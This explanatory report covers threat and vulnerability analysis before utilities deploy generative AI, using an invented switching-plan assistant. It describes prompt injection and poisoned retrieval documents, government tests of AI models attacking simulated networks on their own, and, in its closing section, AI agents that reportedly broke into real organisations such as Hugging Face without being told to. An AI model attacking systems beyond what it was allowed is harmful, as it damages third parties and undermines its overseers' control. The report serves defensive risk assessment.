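# Threat and vulnerability analysis before deploying generative AI in critical industries

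## What is assessed, and the terms the assessment uses

Threat and vulnerability analysis identifies, before a system goes into service, who or what could cause harm through it, how they could do so, and how bad the result would be. Power companies, water utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure have long done this for their control systems and office networks. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, some began to try generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, and had to extend the analysis to cover it.

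The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with its Australian counterpart and seven other government agencies, and published it in December 2025. The nine agencies come from seven countries. Their four principles are that operators should understand AI and its particular risks, ask whether a given use belongs in an industrial setting at all, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. Following the advice is voluntary.

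### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. It answers a request by building up text piece by piece from these predictions. Developers usually add some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. Prediction alone does not check the answer against the world, so a fluent answer can be false. A plausible invention of this kind is usually called a hallucination.

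A general-purpose model has little or no information about a particular substation. Retrieval supplies it by searching a store of documents, picking passages that look relevant and adding them to the model's input with the user's question. The quality of the store therefore limits the quality of the answer. Retrieval also opens a route for prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, because the model receives documents and instructions as one stream of text.

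In an AI agent, the model also selects actions and carries them out through software tools. For example, an electricity transmission operator might want an assistant to draft switching plans, the ordered lists of breakers and disconnectors to operate so that crews can work on equipment safely. An engineer approves every plan. If the assistant only drafts plans, it is a language model with retrieval. It becomes an agent when the operator also lets it file outage requests, because a wrong output can then have effects before anyone reads it.

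It is hard to say exactly how far utilities have progressed in adopting generative AI. Deloitte, the consultancy, surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities in April 2026. According to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*, 68 percent were piloting or deploying generative AI and 38 percent agentic AI. Those figures don't distinguish small trials from tools that a whole department relies on. In an S&P Global survey that asked about the depth of adoption, 35 percent of energy and utility companies called generative AI "fully integrated" across the organisation. In an October 2025 survey reported by the trade magazine POWER, 42 percent of energy executives still placed their companies in the exploratory or early stages. These two results can both be true, but "fully integrated" is each company's description of itself.

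*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a suppliers' working group at the International Society of Automation, lists customer service, support for the company's own engineers and workflow improvements as uses of the tools. The invented switching assistant is a plausible next step from supporting engineers.

Regulators have only begun to examine how utilities use AI. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, including whether it is generative (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). Connecticut's attorney general asked for a similar review in October. He said in his petition that he knew the state's utilities used AI, but that the extent was not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). The companies themselves may not fully know how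 their AI is used. One expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why (Wilden, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, 2026).

### Where the system sits

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Information technology (IT) covers office systems such as email, finance, document stores and work orders. When IT fails, a company typically loses information, exposes it or cannot access it, whereas an OT failure may have physical effects, such as a breaker opening or a tank overflowing. OT can also have strict time limits, in which case a correct answer that arrives late is a failure.

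Engineers commonly draw an industrial network as a stack of layers called the Purdue model. The easiest way to understand the model is to follow a single measurement, such as the temperature of a transformer, up through the layers.

At level 0, a sensor takes the reading. Engineers train predictive models on data from field devices like this one. Level 1 holds the local controllers, which can act on the reading on their own, and some modern ones run a small pre-trained model that flags abnormal patterns. At level 2, the reading appears on an operator's screen in the local supervisory system, where a model may detect early signs of equipment trouble and raise an alert. Level 3 covers the whole site. Its historian, a database of past measurements, holds years of such readings, and a model can use them to estimate when the transformer will need maintenance. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks,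 where a language model might summarise the transformer's history for a budget request or help prepare the work order.

CISA and its partners accordingly place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the levels below. This placement reflects common practice, which can change. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reviewed government reports on AI in the financial, water and energy sectors and found no explicit example of generative AI in OT. According to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, most suppliers of industrial control systems offered some form of AI by April 2025. An operator may therefore acquire AI at the lower levels through an ordinary equipment purchase.

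Another limit of the Purdue model matters more for the invented assistant. The layers show how machines connect, but not how a system can influence equipment through people. The assistant would sit at level 4 with no connection to the controls, yet each plan it drafts ends with somebody operating a disconnector at level 0. Saying that it has no write access would be accurate about the network but would understate the risk, because its plans can still affect the equipment through the engineer.

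The suppliers' briefing relies almost entirely on a person, whom it calls the "command broker", to take the final decision. It says generative AI may advise that person but must not control high-consequence systems on its own. The main reason it gives is that the output varies from one run to the next. This seems weaker than its other reason, because a model that gives the same output every time can still be wrong. The stronger reason is that software this complex has too many paths for anyone to verify them all.

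CISA and its partners reach nearly the same conclusion, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Formally, a model that drafts a switching plan is not making a safety decision, because the engineer decides. This is less clear if the engineer signs forty drafts a week and has stopped checking them.

### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

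People use these four words loosely in conversation, and an assessment goes wrong quickly if they stay loose.

A threat is a person, organisation, event or system that could cause harm, together with its means and opportunity. Hostile intelligence services and floods are both threats. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, its suppliers or its users that a threat can exploit or an accident can expose. For example, a document store is vulnerable if any contractor can edit it. Consequence is the harm to people, equipment, service or information if something goes wrong, however likely that harm is.

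Risk brings in the likelihood. CISA and its partners take over the definition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which risk is a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. In the simplest form,

risk = probability of the event × consequence.

The suppliers' briefing uses an older three-part form that combines threat, vulnerability and consequence. The two forms are compatible, because the probability of a deliberate attack succeeding is the probability that someone tries multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds. Knowledge about threats mainly helps estimate the first factor, and knowledge about vulnerabilities mainly helps estimate the second. Treating the factors separately is a simplification, because attackers notice weaknesses, so a serious vulnerability can also make an attempt more likely.

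When the agencies apply the definition to AI, they narrow it to the risk that *integrating* AI into a system will cause a harmful event. Engineers made mistakes in switching plans before they had language models. Those mistakes are the baseline, and the assessment has to determine how much the assistant adds to them or reduces them.

### Safety analysis and security analysis

*Mitigating AI Risk*, the 2024 guidelines from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for infrastructure operators, uses the NIST definition of safety, under which a system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it.

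A safety analysis, or hazard analysis, starts from the state that must never occur, such as a crew working on a live conductor, and works backwards through the faults, slips and conditions that could produce it. It does not assume that anyone intends harm. A security analysis usually starts from someone with a purpose and traces what that person could reach. A hazard analyst can often treat faults as events with a rate, so two independent safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred will fail together one time in ten thousand. That calculation does not hold against an attacker who has studied both safeguards and can arrange for them to fail together.

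Generative AI needs both a hazard analysis and a security review because a model can produce the same wrong step on its own or because someone induced it to. An assistant that hallucinates inside a well-defended network would pass a security review. A hazard analysis alone would estimate the rate of document errors without identifying who can write to the document store.

Participants at the June 2024 workshop behind the report by Crichton and colleagues described confusion between "AI safety" and "AI security", and uncertainty about how to use NIST's AI risk framework alongside its cybersecurity framework. Inconsistent use of "safety" adds to the confusion. In the joint guidance, "safety" on its own always means physical, functional safety, and the agencies leave out fairness, bias and harmful content, which many AI developers would also call safety issues.

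### Two government groupings of the risks

DHS sorted the risks into three groups, based on sector-by-sector assessments that US agencies completed in January 2024, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. The first is attacks using AI to plan, improve or scale up physical or cyber attacks on infrastructure. The second is attacks on the AI systems that support infrastructure. The third is failures of design and implementation, which ClearanceJobs, using the department's longer wording, describes as deficiencies in the planning, structure, implementation or execution of an AI tool that lead to malfunctions or other unintended consequences.

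U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) describes an April 2024 assessment, now mainly of historical interest, that has four categories: unintended AI failures, attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI, and a compromised supply chain for AI software. The first three match the DHS groups almost one for one, but DHS has no separate heading for the supply chain and would presumably count a tampered model or software library as an attack on AI. The separate heading suits a company that rents its model from a cloud provider, because that company cannot inspect or repair most of what it depends on and has to protect itself largely through purchasing and contracts.

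For a deployment decision, attacks using AI differ from the other groups because an operator faces them even if it rejects the assistant. Deploying the assistant introduces or increases the risks in the other groups.

### One wrong step from two manuals

A single case can fit more than one of these definitions. Suppose a contractor wrote a manual for one bay of a substation belonging to the invented operator. The operator later rebuilt the bay and added a second line feeding it, so a crew now has to open two disconnectors instead of one. The assistant retrieves a manual that lists only one, either because nobody withdrew the old version or because somebody deliberately deleted the second disconnector from an up-to-date version. In both cases, the assistant drafts a plan with a step missing. If the engineer approves the plan and the checks on site also fail, people start work on equipment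 that is still connected to a live line.

The consequence is the same because the current does not depend on anyone's motives, so an assessor can record it without knowing which account is true.

For the outdated manual, the likelihood is a rate that the operator can estimate by sampling. In an invented example, one job in 200 brings up an outdated manual, the error gets into the draft half the time, and the engineer misses it one time in 20. That makes one bad approval in 8,000 plans, or about one every two years for an operator that draws up 4,000 plans a year. Matt Wakefield of EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, told EPRI Journal (2026) that many utility data sources are known not to be fully accurate. He named geographical information systems, not contractors' manuals, but manuals go out of date in much the same way.

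No comparable rate exists for the altered manual, because an alteration depends on whether a particular person has access, a reason and the patience to wait. The one-in-20 figure no longer applies either, because someone who knows how the engineers work will remove a step they tend to overlook. The same missing step has the same consequences whether it was left out by accident or on purpose, but accidents affect whichever manuals are old, while an attacker can choose the bay and the manual where an omission does the most harm. An assessor who has only looked at past document errors may never have considered the most harmful omission.

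The outdated file and the altered one also need different defences. Expiry dates and a named owner for each manual will catch the outdated file but not the altered one, which carries a current date. A digital signature can expose the alteration if it was made after the contractor signed the file, but the outdated manual will pass the check because it is genuine. Filters that look for prompt injection may well miss both, since neither file need contain any instruction to the model, only a list with an item missing. Finding the outdated file calls for a search for other manuals of the same age, while finding the altered one calls for an investigation of everything touched by the account that changed it.

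One defence against the missing step, whatever its cause, is for an engineer to compare the draft with the substation's current diagram, without relying on the manual. Before the assistant was introduced, an engineer who opened the old manual would at least have seen the date on its cover. An engineer reading the assistant's draft doesn't see that date unless the operator requires every step to show its source and revision. The assistant adds this risk, in the sense the agencies define, whether or not there is an attacker.

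Under the DHS scheme, the outdated manual is a failure of implementation and the altered one is an attack on an AI system. Many companies would send the two to different departments. A participant in the workshop that Crichton and colleagues reported called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives pass among themselves. The comparison with the current diagram could end up with no owner in this way, because each department has reason to think it belongs to the other.

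## Use case and consequence: deciding how much is at stake

The missing disconnector is dangerous because of how people use the draft. If the operator used the same language model to summarise the minutes of a staff meeting and it made the same mistake, leaving out one item, the likely result would be a forgotten errand. By testing the model on its own, the operator can learn how often it drops an item from a list, but not whether the omission would waste five minutes or kill someone.

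An assessment covers one use case, meaning one task that particular people do with the model, using particular data. A company that approves a model once and then lets every department use it has not examined most of its risk.

Operators largely have to describe their own use cases. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that NIST was starting work on a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure and asked operators for examples of current and emerging uses. Even where an industry scheme sorts uses into tiers, as EPRI's SAFERai.power initiative does, an operator first has to describe its use precisely enough to place it in one.

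### What the scope has to fix

The written scope has to specify the task, the users, the data the system reads, the actions it may take, how fast it works, whether anyone can reverse its errors, and what happens when it is off.

A real system like the invented assistant shows why these matter. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's transmission grid, receives requests to take lines and generators out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot in which a language model with retrieval helps CAISO's staff check those requests. The software supplier OATI built the tool and calls it Genie.

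"Checking outage requests" is still too loose a description of a task. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, OATI split the work among several agents. One picks out keywords in a request and its free-text notes, another searches for similar past outages, and others compile nightly reports. CAISO's staff tested the agents one at a time, because OATI expected some hallucinations and did not want to wait until the system was finished to look for them.

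Users matter because the same output can help one person and mislead another. EPRI (2026) demonstrated aLLarMa, a tool that explains grid alarms in plain English. Its expert mode gives shorter explanations without context. That may suit an experienced controller, but a trainee who leaves it on loses the background that would help them notice when an explanation makes no sense. The scope should also list people who never open the tool, such as a crew working from a plan it drafted.

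The list of data sources determines what the operator has to protect. Genie reads records of past outages, operating procedures and CAISO's dictionary of terms, and it runs in OATI's data centres, where CAISO already kept its data. If CAISO connected Genie to incoming email, the task would stay the same, but strangers could add text to its input.

The speed figures come from the supplier, OATI. Its account of a 2026 conference panel, *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro), reports that Genie is now in production and analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, or about one a second. The same work takes CAISO's analysts around 40 hours in total for each day of outages. Genie's pace is tolerable because reviewers see the results before anything happens and make the decisions themselves. If the tool acted on each request at once, they would have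 no time to intervene.

Khuhro gives no error rate. CAISO's first measure of success was also time, specifically whether reviews got faster, according to Latitude Media. An operator also needs to measure missed problems, because a review that misses problems can finish sooner.

A false outage request is easy to withdraw, but by then other people may have planned around it. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan explain that CAISO uses each request in market operations and reliability studies.

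CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual work when the AI system is off. If a drafting assistant fails, engineers can write plans by hand as they did before, but they may not be able to write enough of them. CAISO's requests peak in spring and autumn, so a company that has shrunk its team because of the assistant may have to postpone maintenance if the assistant fails in October.

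An assessment's scope also goes out of date when the tool gains a new use. In 2026, EPRI added a feature named "Basic Suggested Actions" to aLLarMa, so a controller who had used it to understand an alarm could now get advice on how to respond. Giving advice is a different use case from explaining an alarm, so an assessment of the earlier version doesn't cover it.

### How much the system may do on its own

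CISA and its partners distinguish between more passive AI, whose recommendations a company can put through its existing change-management process, and active AI, which directly influences control. They urge caution with active AI because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

This distinction is too coarse for the invented assistant. A finer scale would have five levels: explaining a situation, suggesting a step, drafting a whole plan for approval, acting in an office system, and operating equipment. Version 1 only drafts, while version 2 also acts in an office system by filing outage requests. Both would count as fairly passive in the agencies' terms because neither operates equipment, even though version 2 takes actions nobody has approved.

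More autonomy usually means more risk, but the consequence of an error can matter more. EPRI is developing an assistant called Raphson, which uses many AI agents to carry out grid planning studies once an engineer has approved the scope of work. The agents run simulations, so the engineer can discard a bad run and repeat it. A tool that advises a controller who has thirty seconds to decide which breaker to open has less autonomy but could do far more damage. Raphson would also become more dangerous if someone copied a protection setting from one of its studies into a real relay without checking it.

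Khuhro reports another distinction, from Vikas Singhvi of EPRI, between process automation, such as writing reports and plans, and decision support, which suggests actions. An assessor should treat the invented assistant as decision support because every line of the document it produces is an instruction to operate a particular piece of equipment, although a purchasing department could reasonably see it as a tool for producing documents.

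### Asking whether an older tool would do

CISA and its partners advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need. They illustrate the assessment with a fictional company that wants AI to predict failures in an industrial generator 30 days in advance. The company will consider the system a success if downtime falls by 25 percent, maintenance costs fall by 15 percent and overall equipment effectiveness rises by 10 percent. Data collection must not push network use above 80 percent of bandwidth, and false alarms must be rare.

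The only risk the agencies state for this example is that the company might replace equipment too early. It seems odd that they omit the risk of the model missing a failing generator, which could do more harm, especially if the maintenance team has skipped an inspection because of the model's output. The example covers this risk indirectly by requiring reliable failure detection, but assessors should still record the harm explicitly.

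The generator example uses a predictive model, which turns sensor readings into forecasts. Engineers can compare the forecasts with what happened and count misses and false alarms, although a repair made after a warning can hide whether the warning was right.

If the company also wanted a generative model to write the repair instructions, the output could go wrong in many more ways than a forecast can. The instructions might omit a step, reverse two steps, name the wrong bearing or cite a procedure that doesn't exist. No single success rate captures all these errors, so the company would have to decide which ones are critical and have experts mark samples. One good answer would be weak evidence of reliability, because the same request might produce different text next time. The company would also have to guard the documents the model reads against prompt injection. A model that reads only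 vibration figures isn't exposed to prompt injection, though somebody could still falsify the figures.

For switching plans, the established alternative might be an approved template for each bay, plus software that checks every step against a current model of the network. Engineers can't use templates to interpret a contractor's manual, but templates avoid the risk of a draft including a disconnector that doesn't exist. If most of the operator's plans repeat standard isolations, the operator could use templates for those and keep the assistant for unusual jobs, although engineers have the least to compare a draft with on those jobs.

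The two approaches can work together. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that proposes switching actions during wildfire shutoffs, when utilities cut power to some lines in dangerous weather. The researchers trained it to imitate the decisions of an optimisation program, and it answers in a restricted format so that existing grid-analysis tools can check its proposals. An operator following the agencies' advice would want to know what the language model adds to the program it learned from. The model's task is also narrower than maintenance switching because it only opens lines. A maintenance plan has to close them again, which is dangerous if anyone is still working on them.

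### Working back from the worst event

Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) starts from the events an organisation cannot tolerate, whereas a business case starts from the benefit. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed CCE to help utilities resist cyber-enabled sabotage (Oberhaus, 2025, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*). *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) and its companion documents divide the work into four phases.

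In the first phase, engineers and security staff agree on a threshold, for example a transmission outage that costs more than a million dollars to repair. They list events that would cross it, drawing on past human errors, equipment failures and natural disasters as well as attacks, and then drop any that nobody could cause through computers. They assume that the attacker already has access and every credential, understands the equipment and has ample resources, so they don't have to argue about whether anyone could get in.

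The team then scores each event from 0 to 5 on six criteria and multiplies each score by a weight. With the weights in the laboratory's example,

points = 3 × area affected + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth of attack + 2 × confidence in the restored system + 2 × safety + 1 × cost.

A higher score always means a worse result, so 5 for confidence means the owner doesn't trust the restored system. Freeman and colleagues apply the formula to an accident at a new power plant. A power interruption disabled the control system, and the pumps that should have kept a steam turbine lubricated did not start. The turbine was wrecked. Repairs cost $12 million, and the lost income was $30 million. The event scores 38 out of a maximum of 70 points, or 54 percent.

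The second phase starts with the equipment that would have to malfunction and works backwards to the systems, suppliers, documents and people that could cause it to. The team looks for unverified trust, where the organisation relies on something that nobody checks. In the third phase, the team plans the attack as an attacker would and looks for choke points that many attack routes share.

In the fourth phase, the team first looks for protections, which are changes that make the event impossible to cause by computer. For example, if a computer controls the pump that fills a storage tank, a separate float switch can physically cut the pump's power when the tank is full, so an attacker who has taken over the computer still can't make the tank overflow. If no such protection is practical, the team turns to detecting, containing and recovering from the attack.

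CCE suits AI because it lets a team work out which consequences matter before debating likelihood, which is usually the least reliable number in an assessment of new technology. The list of intolerable events also stays valid if a cloud provider replaces the model underneath the assistant, since a live power line is just as deadly whichever model is in use. Physical safeguards such as float switches work equally well against hallucinations and attackers.

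The method can miss frequent small harms. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021), the laboratory carries out Tier 1 engagements with organisations whose services are highly critical to national security, and Freeman and colleagues call CCE a triage activity. Suppose one in five of the assistant's drafts needs fifteen minutes of correction. Over 4,000 plans a year, the invented operator's engineers would spend 200 hours on corrections, but no single draft would be serious enough to be listed as a catastrophe. Ignoring small errors also loses evidence about how the rare ones might arise, because only the small ones are common enough to count.

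The scoring has a more serious problem for the switching assistant, because it can rank a worker's death far below the wrecked turbine. With the example weights, an event that kills one worker and has no other effect gets 10 points out of 70, or 14 percent. If the team also rates the other five criteria as low instead of zero, the total is still only 31 percent. Freeman and colleagues tell organisations to adjust the weights to their own priorities, but raising the safety weight to 3, the usual maximum, only lifts the 14 percent to 20. It would be simpler to add a rule to the threshold that any event that could kill someone stays on the list whatever its score.

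### The invented switching assistant in full

The invented operator's assistant runs on a cloud-hosted language model and retrieves passages from the operator's procedures, equipment records and documents supplied by contractors. It has no live feed from the control room, so it can't check whether a given breaker is open. A switching engineer describes the job, receives a draft plan, and corrects, approves or rejects it. Control-room staff and field crews then carry out the approved plan without using the assistant.

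| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drafts switching plans | Drafts plans and files outage requests |
| Who relies on the output | Switching engineers, control-room staff, field crews | The same people, plus outage planners |
| Data read | Procedures, equipment records, contractor documents | The same |
| Actions without approval | None | Files requests in the work-management system |
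| When an error takes effect | When staff carry out an approved plan | At once for a request; as in version 1 for a plan |
| Reversing an error | Possible until switching begins | Planners can withdraw a request, but others may have acted on it |
| When the assistant is off | Engineers draft by hand | Engineers also file by hand, and check what the assistant has already filed |
| Write access to the control system | None | None |
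| Worst outcome | A line is live while people work on it | The same |

Version 1 could lead to the outcome in the last row by omitting a disconnector, as with the two manuals, and leaving a line live while a crew works on it. It could also put the reconnection before the step that confirms the crew has left. Either way, people would carry out the error because they trusted an approved plan. Freeman and colleagues allow for this in attacks by counting people among the possible targets and noting that those people may take part unwittingly.

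Version 2 has the same worst outcome, but there is another way it could happen. Suppose Version 2 files a request for the right line but gives the finishing time as noon instead of four o'clock. The planners schedule the line's return for noon, and an engineer asks for a plan to match. A sound permit procedure would prevent the accident at that point, because nobody reconnects the line until the crew's leader has confirmed that everyone is clear, but it might not if staff have fallen into the habit of trusting the schedule.

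Far more often, version 2 would cause smaller problems, such as a crew waiting at a substation for an outage that planners had booked for another day. Still, the work-management system is more than ordinary office software. Freeman and colleagues include maintenance-ticketing and electronic-tagging systems among their examples of automation that an attacker might target. If the operator rated the two versions only by their worst outcome, both would get the same rating, even though version 2 adds new routes to harm and removes the approval step from one of them.

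The closest equivalent to a float switch here is the crew's procedure at the line. Before touching a conductor, the crew tests it for voltage and connects it to earth, and somebody padlocks the open disconnectors. These steps have to be a standing rule, whatever the plan contains, because if the earthing steps appear only in the plan, the assistant can omit them too. Under this rule, a bad draft can't hurt the crew unless something also goes wrong on site. Before approving even version 1, the operator should find out how reliably its crews follow the rule when they are behind schedule.

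## Threats: who or what could cause harm

A crew that is behind schedule may receive a bad draft by chance, or because somebody chose the manual and the day. Security analysts describe such a person or group by what they want (intent), what they can do (capability) and what they can already reach (access). Floods and worn breakers have no intent, so an assessor asks only how often they occur and what they damage.

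Intent can change quickly, such as when two governments fall out or a technician is passed over for promotion. Access usually takes longer to acquire and leaves traces, such as an unexplained account. Planning around what people could do with their access is therefore safer than planning around guesses about their motives, although motive helps predict what an attacker would do first.

### Who might attack, and what they would want

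A hostile state may want access to a power company's network years before it wants to cause an outage. The attackers who cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015 had spent months in the distribution companies' networks beforehand. In February 2024, CISA and its partners reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. A group like this has the skill to alter a manual, but it would probably prefer to read documents in peacetime, because altering one to cause a single accident could expose its access. The hypothetical assistant gathers procedures, equipment records and contractors' documents in one searchable place, and an intruder could quietly copy them without causing any symptom that an engineer would notice.

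Criminal groups mostly want money. They would gain little from a plan with a missing disconnector, but they might encrypt the document store and the work-management system and demand a ransom. They tend to use whatever access is easy to get, including passwords bought from other criminals. The likely result is that, at a time the criminals choose, the operator's engineers have to go back to writing plans by hand.

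An insider needs little technical skill and starts with access that a foreign group might need years to get. A disgruntled engineer knows which steps in a procedure colleagues read closely and which they skim. Other insiders mean no harm but paste a procedure into a public chatbot to save time. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, calls such unapproved use "shadow AI" and compares it to a lasting insider threat, because operational data ends up on outside servers that the company doesn't oversee.

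An attacker who compromises a supplier can use that supplier's access to harm an operator. The contractor who writes manuals for the invented operator may be honest and careful and still send an altered file, because someone has broken into the contractor's computers. The cloud provider could pass on a problem in the same way. A supplier often serves several utilities, so one break-in may harm more than one of them.

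Opportunists try the same known weaknesses on thousands of organisations and follow up wherever one works, with no particular interest in the operator. Lack of skill has usually stopped them once they are inside, so a tool that supplies skill adds more to their capability than to an intelligence service's.

### Listing what attackers do

Many security teams use ATT&CK to decide what to look for on their networks, which these profiles don't cover. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, compiles this catalogue of attacker behaviour from reports of real attacks. ATT&CK sorts behaviour into tactics, an attacker's aims at a given stage, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. For example, getting into a network is a tactic, and using a stolen password is one technique for it. The version for industrial control systems adds tactics that have little relevance to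 office networks, such as preventing safety systems from responding or interfering with the control of a physical process.

ATLAS is MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI systems. It includes prompt injection and planting false material in the documents that a model retrieves. Some of its entries come from researchers' demonstrations, so an entry doesn't always mean that a criminal has used the technique.

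A team typically takes one profile, goes through the tactics in order, marks the techniques that this attacker could use, and notes whether anything would prevent or at least record each one. If the invented operator did this for the altered manual, it would find the contractor's stolen password in ATT&CK, the planted falsehood in ATLAS and the loss of safety in the industrial catalogue. The step in which an honest engineer approves a false plan does not fit well in any of the three. A team that works only from the lists could leave that step out, even though it is the operator's best chance to stop the attack.

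Nor do the catalogues give frequencies. They can't tell an operator whether to expect a technique every month or never.

### What the assistant adds

If the operator cancelled the assistant tomorrow, foreign intelligence services would still be interested in its network and criminals would still send its staff fake invoices. Andrew McClure, who heads the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, told a conference in September 2026 that adversaries were focused on critical infrastructure and that energy was "at the top of that list", MeriTalk reported. This is the baseline threat. Deployment adds an increment, which in its simplest form is

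added risk = (A₁ × S₁ − A₀ × S₀) × consequence.

A is the number of serious attempts a year and S is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The subscript 1 stands for the company with the assistant, and 0 for the same company without it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the operator expects a capable intruder to try to cause a bad switching operation once every 20 years, with or without the assistant. An intruder who alters documents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without the assistant, because engineers consult several documents and know the equipment, and a 1 in 100 chance with it. The assistant therefore adds 0.05 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.00045 successful attacks a year, or about one every 2,200 years. If AI makes break-ins easier and these attempts happen every ten years instead, the added risk doubles even though the assistant hasn't changed.

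Only the risk that the assistant adds should count against deploying it, because refusing the assistant would leave all other risk in place. An operator that counted all of its existing risk against every project would reject even a project that made it safer. But the existing risk still determines how likely anyone is to try each route of attack, so the sum includes the intruder's arrival rate.

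If each team looks only at the risk its own project adds, nobody will notice if twenty small increases add up to a large one, so somebody has to keep a running total. If the risk is already intolerable without the assistant, for example because any visitor to the contractors' portal can replace a file, the operator should repair the portal before debating how much risk the assistant would add.

The comparison also has to include what staff actually do. POWER reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, found more than 1,800 AI applications across its customers' systems, many of which no security team had approved. If the hypothetical operator's engineers already paste manuals into a public chatbot, an approved assistant could reduce leaks, provided they stop using the chatbot.

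The baseline figures deserve some suspicion. POWER also cites a count of attacks by adversaries who use AI, which rose 89 percent in a year, but the count comes from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks. More importantly, the count would rise even if attackers only started using a chatbot to correct the grammar in their emails. Controlled tests give a better idea of what AI lets an attacker do.

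### How far AI has changed attackers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 computers, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model attempts the attack on its own and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

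In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May, a later version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

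The samples are so small that, even if the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap of three or more would appear by chance about one time in four.

The result on AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, matters more to a utility. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview failed, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment. The May version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

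Both networks leave out much of what an attacker would face at a well-run utility. They have no active defenders, a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compares OpenAI's September 2026 model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded in every network attack exercise, compared with 94 percent for Sol, and in every exercise on finding and exploiting weaknesses, compared with 85 percent. It scored 52 percent on evading detection, against Sol's 51. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI reports that Astra found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system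 from an ordinary user's account. These findings needn't conflict, since compromising one component is not the same as breaching a whole defended company, but they suggest that an operator should rely on detecting intruders at least as much as on keeping them out.

Criminals and opportunists without access to the best models can still download open-weight models, whose makers publish the model itself and so cannot monitor or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best of these performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI put the cost of a full attempt on one of its networks at about $46 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model it tested, and $1.19 for the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an opportunist can afford many failed attempts.

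Utilities have particular trouble fixing known weaknesses quickly. POWER notes that they often can't update industrial software without a planned outage and the supplier's help, so a weakness may stay open for months or years. Estimates of attackers' skill also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete in its narrower cyber tests was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year, and later models exceeded that trend. An operator that reviews its threat profiles once a year will therefore rely on outdated ones for much of that year.

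Thapa and colleagues are more cautious about attacks on infrastructure. They find the best evidence for attacks in which AI assists a person, and weaker evidence for AI that compromises infrastructure independently. Their main search for sources ended in January 2026, before the Mythos Preview results, so their finding about independent attacks may need revising. It still holds, as they also caution, that anyone attacking industrial equipment has to understand the physical process and the engineering of the particular site.

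A general model lacks information about which disconnectors isolate which line, but the document store for the invented operator's assistant contains it in searchable form. An intruder with a capable model of their own would find much of the missing information there, so the store may need stronger protection than the assistant.

### When nobody orders the attack

A person chose the target in all of these tests, but in July 2026 several AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

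In one case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the incident exposed vulnerabilities and that OpenAI responded with strict controls on training and evaluations. Its safeguards for using Astra internally now include monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the model's work.

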